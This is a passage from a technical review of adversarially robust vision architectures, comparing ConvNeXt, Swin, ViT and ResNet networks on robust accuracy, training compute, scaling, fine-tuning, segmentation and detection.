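| Later downsampling in place of the stem's pooling layer | 33.1 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 32.6 |
| Dilated kernels, with gaps between their points | 28.4 |

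SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function similar to GELU. Squeeze-and-excitation averages each channel over the whole grid, passes the averages through two small layers and uses the results to scale each channel. With 50,000 test images, the sampling error is about 0.2 points, but each design apparently had only one training run, and the two papers give slightly different scores for the unmodified ResNet-50, 30.43% and 30.59%.

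Results on large kernels and smooth activations favor ConvNeXt, but Peng and colleagues found that two of its other features, an inverted bottleneck and fewer activation layers, reduce robustness. ConvNeXt still beats RobArch by several points. In 2022, Croce and Hein also measured a drop from the inverted bottleneck, but the remaining changes more than made up for it. Good components don't always combine well. Three changes to the layer widths reached 31.3%, 32.1% and 32.0% separately, but only 31.0% together.

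The most general rule in *Robust Principles* concerns depth and width. For a network with n stages, where stage i has Dᵢ blocks and Wᵢ channels in its main convolution, the width-depth ratio is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

The sum omits the last stage because earlier work had found that shrinking that stage improves robustness. Peng and colleagues trained randomly sampled networks with three to six stages and found the best results for width-to-depth ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. ResNet-50 has widths of 64, 128 and 256 and depths of 3, 4 and 6 in its first three stages, which gives an average ratio of 32, so it would have to be deeper and narrower to fall within that range.

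The same formula gives about 46 for ConvNeXt-T and 69 for Swin-T, both far outside the recommended range. Either these networks would also improve if made deeper and narrower, or the rule holds only for ordinary convolutions. The second seems more likely because depthwise convolutions and attention use their channels differently, but a ConvNeXt with a lower ratio would be worth testing.

Applying the new rules raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-101 from 39.78% to 46.26%, and that of a WideResNet-101-2 from 42.00% to 48.94%. These are large gains for networks without attention or depthwise convolutions, but the WideResNet-101-2 is still 0.5 points below ConvNeXt-T.

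Some of RobArch's gain comes from extra computation. In a ResNet, a block has about four times as many parameters as one in the previous stage, but needs about the same number of operations because its feature map has a quarter as many positions. RobArch's layout removes two blocks from the last stage and adds 13 to the earlier ones. The parameter count hardly changes, but RobArch-S needs 6.3 billion operations, 54% more than ResNet-50.

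If each doubling of FLOPs adds 2 to 4 points of robust accuracy, the extra operations in RobArch-S would explain 1 to 2.5 points of its 9-point lead over ResNet-50. Extra computation would explain a larger share of RobArch-L's lead over XCiT-L12, which has as many parameters. RobArch-L scores 1.3 points higher but needs 35% more computation, which would account for about 1 point.

### ConvNeXt against ViT

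Singh and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of two families because they trained ConvNeXt and ViT with the same recipe at several sizes. The networks in each pair differ slightly in FLOPs, so the last column corrects for this by assuming that robust accuracy rises 4 points per doubling of FLOPs, roughly the average rate for these networks.

| Size and training | ViT (%) | ConvNeXt (%) | ConvNeXt's lead (points) | Lead at equal FLOPs (points) |
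|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 50 epochs | 44.0 | 47.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Medium, 50 epochs | 48.8 | 52.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Base, 50 epochs | 52.6 | 54.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Small, 300 epochs | 48.1 | 49.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Base, 250 epochs | 54.7 | 56.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

All the networks have convolutional stems. At small size, longer training raised ViT's score by 4.1 points and ConvNeXt's by 2.0, which cut ConvNeXt's lead by more than half. At base size the gains were 2.1 and 1.8 points, so the lead hardly changed. A 50-epoch comparison therefore exaggerates ConvNeXt's advantage for small networks, and probably for medium ones too, although no medium network was trained for longer. The results cover only two training lengths, so it is unclear whether ViT would eventually catch up.

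Some of the variation in ConvNeXt's lead across sizes may also come from the models' starting weights. The ConvNeXts all started from the same type of public weights, but the three ViTs started from weights produced by three different training recipes. ViT-M's weights, for instance, came from training with only light augmentation.

Which architecture is more robust can also depend on the training recipe. With random weights and random cropping, the small ConvNeXt led ViT by 3.2 points of robust accuracy after 50 epochs. Clean initialisation put ViT ahead by 2.1 points, and adding heavy augmentation put ConvNeXt ahead by 3.5.

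### The cost of training

FLOPs per image measure the compute needed to run a network. Training compute also depends on the number of passes per image, which was 1,200 for the ConvNeXt-B of Liu and colleagues and 250 × 3 = 750 for the two-step ConvNeXt-B of Singh and colleagues.

Singh and colleagues describe the older recipe as about 40% longer, but by this count it is 60% longer. The difference almost disappears when clean training is included, because the public weights took 300 passes and the new stem another 50, bringing the shorter recipe's total to 1,100. Clean initialisation still saves a lot of computation for anyone who can download the weights, but it saves little overall at this training length.

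The number of passes can be converted into operations. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, 750 passes per image make 960 million passes in total. Each includes a forward pass of 16.0 billion multiply-adds and a backward pass that needs about twice as many:

$$9.6 \times 10^8 \;\times\; 1.6 \times 10^{10} \;\times\; 3 \;\approx\; 4.6 \times 10^{19}$$

Clean training adds about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ multiply-adds, for a total of 6.7 × 10¹⁹. The 1,200-pass ConvNeXt-B needed 7.1 × 10¹⁹. These totals are somewhat too high if the software skips weight gradients during attack steps, which need gradients only for the image. Skipping them can roughly halve the compute for an attack step's backward pass.

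ConvNeXt-B classifies 969 images per second on an A100. If a forward and a backward pass together take three times as long as classification, the 750 passes take roughly 830 hours on one A100, or a little over four days on the eight that Singh and colleagues used. Their whole study took around 20,000 GPU hours.

By the same accounting, extra computation is better spent on a larger network than on longer training. Going from 150 to 900 passes gave ConvNeXt-T 2.0 points, or about 0.8 per doubling. The gain per doubling was about the same for ConvNeXt-B, 0.9 for ViT-B and 1.6 for ViT-S, while doubling the network's size gave 3.6 to 4.6 points in the same study.

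ConvNeXt-S reached 52.4% robust accuracy after 50 epochs of adversarial training, 3 points more than ConvNeXt-T reached after 300 epochs. Its adversarial training took only a third as many operations, and its total training, including clean training, took about a quarter fewer operations. However, ConvNeXt-S needs almost twice the computation to classify each image.

Some published training schedules are too uncertain for this kind of accounting. Singh and colleagues list 90 epochs with three attack steps for EasyRobust's Swin-B, which would be 360 passes. Debenedetti and colleagues reported 300 epochs, which would be 1,200 passes with the same three steps.

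### What FLOPs leave out

Two networks with equal FLOPs can differ in speed because a processor also has to move numbers between its memory and its arithmetic units. Layers differ widely in how much arithmetic they do on each number they load.

In a ConvNeXt block, the 7 × 7 depthwise convolution performs 49 multiply-adds for each value it writes and reads roughly one new value, which works out to about 25 multiply-adds per value moved. The widening linear layer in stage 3 performs 589,824 multiply-adds at each position while reading 384 values and writing 1,536, or about 307 per value moved. (Both figures ignore the weights, which the processor can reuse across many images.) An A100 can nominally perform about 200 multiply-adds in the time it takes to move one 32-bit value, so the linear layer can keep the arithmetic units busy, while the depthwise convolution is limited mostly by memory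 bandwidth.

In a ConvNeXt block, the depthwise convolution accounts for only 1.6% of the multiply-adds but about 17% of the values moved by the depthwise and two pointwise layers. Normalisation, GELU and residual additions also move whole tensors but add almost nothing to the FLOPs. Swin also moves data without any multiplication when it splits the feature map into windows, cyclically shifts it and reassembles it.

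ConvNeXt's speed advantage over Swin depends on the hardware. "A ConvNet for the 2020s" reports that ConvNeXt-B is only 2% faster than Swin-B on a V100 but 46% faster on an A100 with settings that suit convolutions. A 46% advantage would allow a larger ConvNeXt to run in the same time, which would add about 1.3 points of robust accuracy at ConvNeXt's rate of 2.3 points per doubling. That is more than the 0.3-point gap between the two networks on RobustBench. On the V100, the speed advantage would add less than 0.1 points.

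Those tests didn't cover training, and the relative speed of a depthwise convolution may differ in the backward pass. The scores above come without training times for a robust Swin and a robust ConvNeXt on the same machine.

Memory capacity also limits training. Singh and colleagues used 864 images per update for ViT-B on their eight A100s but only 756 for ConvNeXt-B, although ConvNeXt-B needs fewer FLOPs. They don't explain the difference, but if they chose the largest batches that fit, ConvNeXt-B needs about 14% more memory per image.

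### Scaling on CIFAR-10

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's performance from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) studied such laws for robust networks in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and colleagues list, their WideResNet-94-16 ranks first, with 73.71% robust accuracy at radius 8/255, and their WideResNet-82-8 ranks third, with 71.59%.

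The names of these networks are enough to compare their computation. A WideResNet-d-k has d layers, and k multiplies the number of channels. Its three stages need about the same computation, since each new stage has twice the channels and a quarter of the positions, so

$$\text{FLOPs} \;\propto\; (d-4)\,k^2$$

WideResNet-82-8 needs about 30% as much computation as a WideResNet-70-16, yet it scores 0.9 points higher than the best ordinary WideResNet-70-16 in the list, which has 70.69%. It is deeper and narrower, with a width-depth ratio of about 15 instead of 35, as Peng and colleagues would recommend. The better score may have causes other than this shape, because the networks come from different studies and may have been trained on different data.

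On CIFAR-10, going from WideResNet-82-8 to WideResNet-94-16 takes 4.6 times the computation and adds 2.1 points of robust accuracy, or about 1 point per doubling of computation. On ImageNet, going from B to L added 2.3 points per doubling for ConvNeXt and 2.9 for Swin. Gains per doubling are steady but modest on both datasets, but the CIFAR-10 rate would be a poor guide to how much a larger Swin or ConvNeXt would gain.

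The two settings differ in data as well as image size. The networks in the ImageNet table had far fewer images for adversarial training than the best CIFAR-10 networks, which also trained on synthetic images. With less data, a larger network may stop improving earlier than a CIFAR-10 scaling law would predict. AdvXL's result with web-scale data suggests that ImageNet accuracy can rise much further when data and network size grow together.

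The effect of architecture also depends on the dataset. The rules in *Robust Principles* raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 by only 1.3 points, from 65.02% to 66.33%, compared with 6.9 points for the WideResNet-101-2 on ImageNet. An earlier CIFAR-10 study even found that squeeze-and-excitation lowered robustness. Peng and colleagues traced this to the reduction ratio, which controls how strongly the first of the two small layers compresses the channels. In their own tests, robustness fell as the ratio rose. They used a ratio of 4 in their ImageNet networks, while the earlier study had tried only 16.

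## What near-equal scores imply for choosing an architecture

At equal size, ConvNeXt and Swin score within about a point of each other on RobustBench, and at base size the gap could easily be chance. This near-tie supports the claim that robustness doesn't need attention, though only in a narrow form. It gives weaker support to the claims that robustness comes from the design features the two networks share, or that architecture hardly matters once the training is good.

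### Robustness without attention

ConvNeXt doesn't use attention, but under the same training recipe it comes within about a point of Swin, which does. Attention is therefore not necessary to reach this level of robustness, about 56% at base size. Croce and Hein's modified ResNet-50, which also has no attention, beat a transformer of similar size in 2022.

The best objection to generalizing from the near-equal scores is that the two architectures are similar. ConvNeXt is modelled on Swin, and Swin's attention is almost as local as a convolution. The scores may show only that a 7 × 7 convolution can replace attention inside a 7 × 7 window. They are much weaker evidence about global attention, for which ViT is the better comparison. ConvNeXt-B is slightly ahead of ViT-B under the L-infinity attack used in training, but ViT-B is well ahead under unseen L2 and L1 attacks.

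The ranking also uses a single radius, but this matters less because the accuracy curves that Liu and colleagues plotted for their adversarially trained networks are nearly parallel across L-infinity radii. So current ImageNet scores against L-infinity attacks don't depend on attention, but global attention may still help against other types of attack.

### The modern-design explanation

Liu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, attributing robustness to modern design features (patchified input images, larger kernels, and fewer activation and normalisation layers) "rather than the self-attention mechanism". ConvNeXt and Swin share these features, ResNets lack them, and the team's ResNets scored much lower. In their introduction, however, they had credited Swin's hierarchical layout together with self-attention.

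The ResNets were also trained with a shorter, older recipe. Swin-S scored 8.9 points higher than ResNet-152, but 6.9 points of its score came from Mixup and the other additions to its recipe. Training choices can therefore produce a difference almost as large as the one that Liu and colleagues attribute to design.

They also didn't isolate any of the features. Other teams did, and only kernel size, of the features on the list, has clear support from their tests. Peng and colleagues found that larger kernels help a ResNet-50 a good deal. In Croce and Hein's experiments, a patch stem alone didn't improve L-infinity robustness, and Singh and colleagues got slightly better results after replacing it. Using fewer activations and normalisations made Croce and Hein's network less robust.

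ViT is another problem for this explanation. It cuts the image into patches, uses few activations and normalisations, and lets every position draw on the whole image, which is more than any large kernel can do. Under Liu and colleagues' recipe, Swin-B scores 7.6 points above ViT-B but only 0.5 above ConvNeXt-B. ViT has the listed features, or something close to them, and still scores much lower, so those features can't be sufficient.

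ViT lacks the four stages with shrinking grids and the local neighbourhoods that ConvNeXt and Swin share. The isotropic ConvNeXt of Singh and colleagues, which keeps one resolution throughout, scored almost the same as ViT-S and 4.4 points below the ordinary ConvNeXt-T. That makes the four-stage layout a better candidate than anything on the list. Its effect probably depends on the training recipe, though, rather than being a fixed 7 points. With clean initialisation and convolutional stems, ViT-B came within 1.5 points of ConvNeXt-B, so much of its deficit under the other recipe may come from unsuitable training.

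Liu and colleagues note that Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L have few blocks in their last stage, which fits an earlier finding that a smaller last stage improves robustness. But ResNet-101 also has a small last stage, with 3, 4, 23 and 3 blocks in its four stages, and it scored only 42.2%.

### Architecture and training

Training recipes have large effects. Singh and colleagues raised ConvNeXt-T from 37.1% to 48.6% without changing any layers. ConvNeXt and Swin tie under a good recipe, but they are alike in almost everything except how positions exchange information, so their tie can't show that other differences in architecture are harmless.

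Some of these differences seem to matter a lot, judging by comparisons with older residual networks. Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-50 with GELU and a ConvNeXt-T for 100 epochs each, using two-step attacks and clean initialisation. ConvNeXt-T scored 9.5 points higher with only about 10% more computation. A ResNet might still catch up with longer training and heavier augmentation.

ConvNeXt and Swin score about the same after training on 1.28 million images, but they might not after training on a billion. AdvXL scored about 71% with web-scale training, but it used a very large plain ViT, and there is no comparable result for ConvNeXt or Swin.

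### ViT and WideResNet on CIFAR

CIFAR-10 offers a partial test because millions of synthetic training images are available for it. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained plain ViTs on the 50 million synthetic images that an earlier team had used for its WideResNet-70-16. Their networks, ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2, cut each 32 × 32 image into patches of 2 × 2 pixels, which is what the "/2" refers to.

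The training used TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training with the loss

$$L(f(x),\,y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on the original image. The second, weighted by β, measures how far the attack shifts the predicted probabilities.

| Network | FLOPs (G) | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
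| WideResNet-70-16 | 38.8 | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| ViT-B/2 | 21.9 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-B/2 | 21.9 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | about 78 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-L/2 | about 78 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

The figure of 78 billion is an estimate that scales ViT-B/2's computation by the number of parameters.

After equal training, ViT-B/2 leads WideResNet-70-16 by 0.62 points, or 62 of the 10,000 test images. Wu and colleagues call this a clear advantage, but the lead is only about one standard error if the two tests are treated as independent. They also tried five values of β, which scored between 70.69% and 71.31% on the test images, and the comparison uses the highest score. With β = 5, the value the earlier team found best for WideResNets, the lead falls to 0.29 points.

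ViT-B/2's advantages in clean accuracy and computation are more convincing. It needs 44% less computation, and on CIFAR-100 its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher and its robust accuracy is nearly the same (42.74% against 42.67%).

ViT-L/2 scores 74.97%, higher than the 73.71% of the WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, even though the WideResNet had more and better synthetic images. (With MeanSparse added, the same WideResNet reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a better attack lowered that to 73.10%.) But ViT-L/2 uses almost 50% more operations than WideResNet-94-16, which needs about 53 billion by the formula for WideResNets.

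The near-tie at 2,000 epochs is useful because the two networks have very different designs. One is an ordinary WideResNet with 3 × 3 kernels, BatchNorm, an activation before every convolution, and no attention or patch stem. It still roughly matches a transformer with global attention. This supports the claim that robustness doesn't require attention, and it counts against the idea that modern design features are essential everywhere. The second point needs some caution, because a 3 × 3 kernel covers as large a share of a 32-pixel-wide image as a 21 × 21 kernel does of a 224-pixel-wide one.

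The result also depends on the extra data. In shorter runs, ViT-B/2 had 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack when trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and 73.8% when synthetic images made up 90% of the training mix. An adversarially trained ViT is a poor choice for a small dataset unless more images or suitable pre-trained weights are available.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the choice of optimiser mattered more for ViT-B/2 than for WideResNet-28-10. Switching the WideResNet from SGD to Lion, a recent optimiser, changed its robust accuracy by 0.1 points, while the ViT reached 75% clean accuracy with SGD and 94% with Lion. Good training therefore can't mean using the same recipe for every architecture.

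Neither ConvNeXt nor Swin took part in these experiments, and Wu and colleagues name Swin as a candidate for future work.

### Clean accuracy lost to adversarial training

If ConvNeXt and Swin have similar robust accuracy, one might choose the network that loses less accuracy on ordinary images. Liu and colleagues measured this on all 50,000 validation images.

| Network | Normal training (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Loss (points) |
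|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2 | 76.1 | 7.1 |
| Swin-S | 83.2 | 75.8 | 7.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 | 77.1 | 6.7 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 | 76.8 | 6.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3 | 78.1 | 6.2 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 | 73.4 | 2.4 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 81.5 | 70.1 | 11.4 |

At sizes S and B, the losses differ by 0.3 points or less, which is no reason to prefer either family. Swin-L has no comparable figure because the only ordinary Swin-L in the comparison was pre-trained on ImageNet-21K.

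Final clean accuracy is a better guide for choosing between robust networks than the amount of clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. ViT-B lost only 2.4 points, but mainly because its ordinary version was weak. An ordinary ViT-B with masked pre-training reached 83.6%, and measured against that network the loss would be 10.2 points.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes the same comparison for the 30 robust ImageNet networks on RobustBench. They were less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture by a mean of 8.5 points and a median of 7.7. ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B lose slightly less. The ten most robust networks average 13.1 points below the best ordinary classifier of any kind, which reaches 91.0%. This larger gap is the relevant one for someone who can choose any network and has the resources to use the best one.

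Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share q of all images carries a full-strength attack, and all errors are equally costly. An ordinary network has clean accuracy Cₙ and gets practically nothing right under attack. A robust one has clean accuracy Cᵣ and robust accuracy R. The two make equally many errors when

$$q = \frac{C_n - C_r}{(C_n - C_r) + R}$$

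The break-even point for ConvNeXt-B is 6.7/(6.7 + 55.8), or about 11%, and Swin-B's is also about 11%. Below that share, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes, but the robust one may still be the better choice if mistakes under attack do more harm than everyday ones, as they usually do in security applications. The robust ConvNeXt-B and the robust Swin-B differ by at most about 0.3 points at any value of q.

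### Training failures and published weights

ConvNeXt has more reported training failures than Swin. In 2022, ConvNeXt-T collapsed to chance accuracy under the usual heavy augmentation, and one-step training caused catastrophic overfitting in Croce and Hein's runs. These failures don't show that Swin is more stable, because the teams that reported them were testing low-compute recipes and didn't train any Swins. Liu and colleagues used three attack steps, rather than one, for every network. A fair test would train both families several times with the same low-compute recipe and count the failures.

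Using published robust weights avoids much of this risk. Liu and colleagues released the networks from their benchmark, including ConvNeXt and Swin at sizes S, B and L. More kinds of ConvNeXt are available, because Singh and colleagues also trained a size T and versions with convolutional stems, which withstand unseen attacks better. A user who needs a small robust backbone can therefore start more easily with ConvNeXt.

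### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Most users fine-tune a pre-trained backbone on their own images instead of using it to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with 40 pre-trained backbones of up to 90 million parameters, including ConvNeXt and Swin at sizes T and B. They fine-tuned each on six small datasets, such as photographs of flowers, aircraft models and satellite views of land, using 10-step L-infinity attacks of radius 4/255. They then measured accuracy on clean images, under L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, and on images with noise, blur or similar damage.

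A ConvNeXt-B with ordinary pre-training on ImageNet-22K ranked first after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, with an average accuracy of 66% over all datasets and tests. CoAtNet-2, a hybrid of convolution and attention, took second and third place with averages of about 63%. Convolutional networks also came first on each of the six datasets.

This is the best evidence for preferring ConvNeXt to Swin, but the study's results for "large convolutional architectures" come from only one network, ConvNeXt-B. The team also tuned the settings within a fixed compute budget instead of giving every backbone the same number of trials.

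Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the TRADES loss improved the average results of convolutional and hybrid networks but made little difference for attention-based ones. Someone comparing ConvNeXt with Swin on their own data should therefore try both losses on both networks.

Robust pre-training helps most when fine-tuning is short or limited. When fine-tuning lasted only five epochs or trained only the last layer, robustly pre-trained backbones took the top three places. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them came ninth out of 80 combinations of backbone and loss. However, the best short or limited runs averaged only 41% to 43%, so full fine-tuning is worth the extra compute where possible. Training just the last layer is still useful as a preliminary test because it takes little compute and its ranking of the combinations predicted the ranking after full fine-tuning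 better than the five-epoch ranking did.

Heuillet and colleagues also included CLIP backbones, and a CLIP-pre-trained ConvNeXt-B came fourth overall. But in Liu and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, CLIP weights lowered a ViT-B's robust accuracy by almost 7 points. Convolution may make CLIP weights easier to adapt, but the studies also differed in dataset, loss and how carefully the researchers tuned the settings.

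### Segmentation and detection

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel and is usually built by adding a decoder to a classification backbone. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) compared backbones that started from ordinary ImageNet weights with backbones that started from robust ones. They then trained all of them adversarially on the segmentation task at radius 4/255.

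They also had to build a better attack. A single perturbation has to cause errors at thousands of pixels at once. The cross-entropy gradient is largest at pixels the model already gets badly wrong, so an ordinary attack uses much of its limited perturbation where it can't cause further errors. Their test suite, SEA, runs three attacks of 300 iterations each, with losses that ignore these pixels or give them little weight.

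The table shows accuracy under SEA at radius 4/255. The second figure in each cell is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions divided by the number in either, averaged over classes.

| Dataset and backbone | Ordinary weights: pixel accuracy / mIoU (%) | Robust weights: pixel accuracy / mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, ConvNeXt-T | 86.7 / 59.0 | 88.6 / 64.9 |
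| PASCAL VOC, ConvNeXt-S | 88.1 / 61.6 | 89.1 / 66.0 |
| ADE20K, ConvNeXt-T | 52.2 / 12.8 | 55.5 / 17.2 |
| ADE20K, ViT-S | 49.0 / 11.1 | 55.3 / 14.9 |

Robust weights helped in every case, and a ConvNeXt-T with robust weights beat the larger ConvNeXt-S with ordinary ones. With two attack steps and 50 epochs on PASCAL VOC, ConvNeXt-T kept only 2.6% pixel accuracy under attack when it started from ordinary weights, but 86.7% when it started from robust ones. The network that started from ordinary weights still scored 93.4% on unattacked images, so that score alone would not have revealed the failure.

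These results favour robust weights more than the results of Heuillet and colleagues do. One possible reason is that Heuillet's winning ConvNeXt-B had ordinary pre-training on far more images than were used to pre-train the robust backbones. Ordinary weights may also need longer training, since 300 epochs of five-step training from them on PASCAL VOC matched 50 epochs from robust weights.

On ADE20K, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S have almost the same pixel accuracy at 4/255, and ConvNeXt-T has the higher mIoU. At 8/255, a larger radius than in training, ViT-S has a pixel accuracy of 33.3% and ConvNeXt-T has 26.4%. The networks had different decoders, so the backbone may not be the cause of the difference. The comparison doesn't include Swin.

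In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) found a similar benefit from robust weights in object detection, where a network must also draw a box around each object. They tested Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, with a ResNet-50 backbone on PASCAL VOC. Average precision, which here counts a box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5, was 58.5% on clean images and 19.0% under an attack of radius 8/255 on the class predictions. With robust weights and a new training recipe, the figures rose to 69.7% and 32.2%. The recipe also changed the optimiser and the training attack, so the weights may not account for all of the improvement.

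Li and colleagues concluded from wider tests that the backbone matters more for robustness than the parts specific to detection. They also found that some earlier detectors had scored well because they were tested with weak attacks. One detector's average precision under attack fell from the reported 41.5% to 0.7% when they changed only the attack's step size.

### Equal robustness, different decisions

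Two networks can have the same score and still make different mistakes. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 black-and-white drawings, the adversarially trained ConvNeXts of Liu and colleagues beat the Swins by 2.3 points at size S, 4.3 at B and 2.2 at L. With ordinary training, ConvNeXt-B was already 5.8 points ahead of Swin-B, so the lead doesn't come from adversarial training. On the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, however, the adversarially trained Swin-L is 4 points better than its ConvNeXt counterpart.

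Reznik and colleagues searched deliberately for disagreements. They took the robust ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L, ViT-B and ResNet-101 of Liu and colleagues and paired them in all six possible ways. For each pair of networks f and g, they looked for an image x that f assigns to class A and g to a different class B, by minimising

$$-\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x)$$

This value is near zero only if both networks are confident in their conflicting answers. The search adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates images, rather than the pixels, so that the results would contain object-like shapes instead of noise. It didn't use gradients, so gradient masking couldn't affect it.

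The team produced 1,008 such images from eight classes, including lions, race cars and container ships. Sixty people then chose between the two candidate labels, with ten people judging each image. The search succeeded for every pair of networks, including ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, so two networks can be similarly robust and still classify some images differently. The team selected these images for disagreement, so the results don't show how often the two networks disagree on ordinary photographs.

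On the images that targeted it, each network's answers matched people's about half the time: 51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B. The majority vote of the other participants matched a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time.

People had to choose between two networks' answers, so every agreement with one network was a disagreement with the other, and the scores had to average about 50%. One network could still have scored well above the others. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network whose judgments matched people's scored 86% to 88% on such images. None of the four networks came close, and Swin-L did no better than ResNet-101, although Swin-L's robust accuracy is 20 points higher.

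Convolutional networks did slightly better on a finer measure that also takes confidence into account. On images that targeted other networks, ConvNeXt-L and ResNet-101 matched human judgments better than Swin-L and ViT-B. But each network was tested on a different set of images, and the study had only one trained copy of each. Reznik and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the difference to architecture.

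On the same images, 17 other robust networks from RobustBench agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average and with one another 67.2% of the time, while pairs of participants agreed 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under attack did not agree measurably more often with participants.
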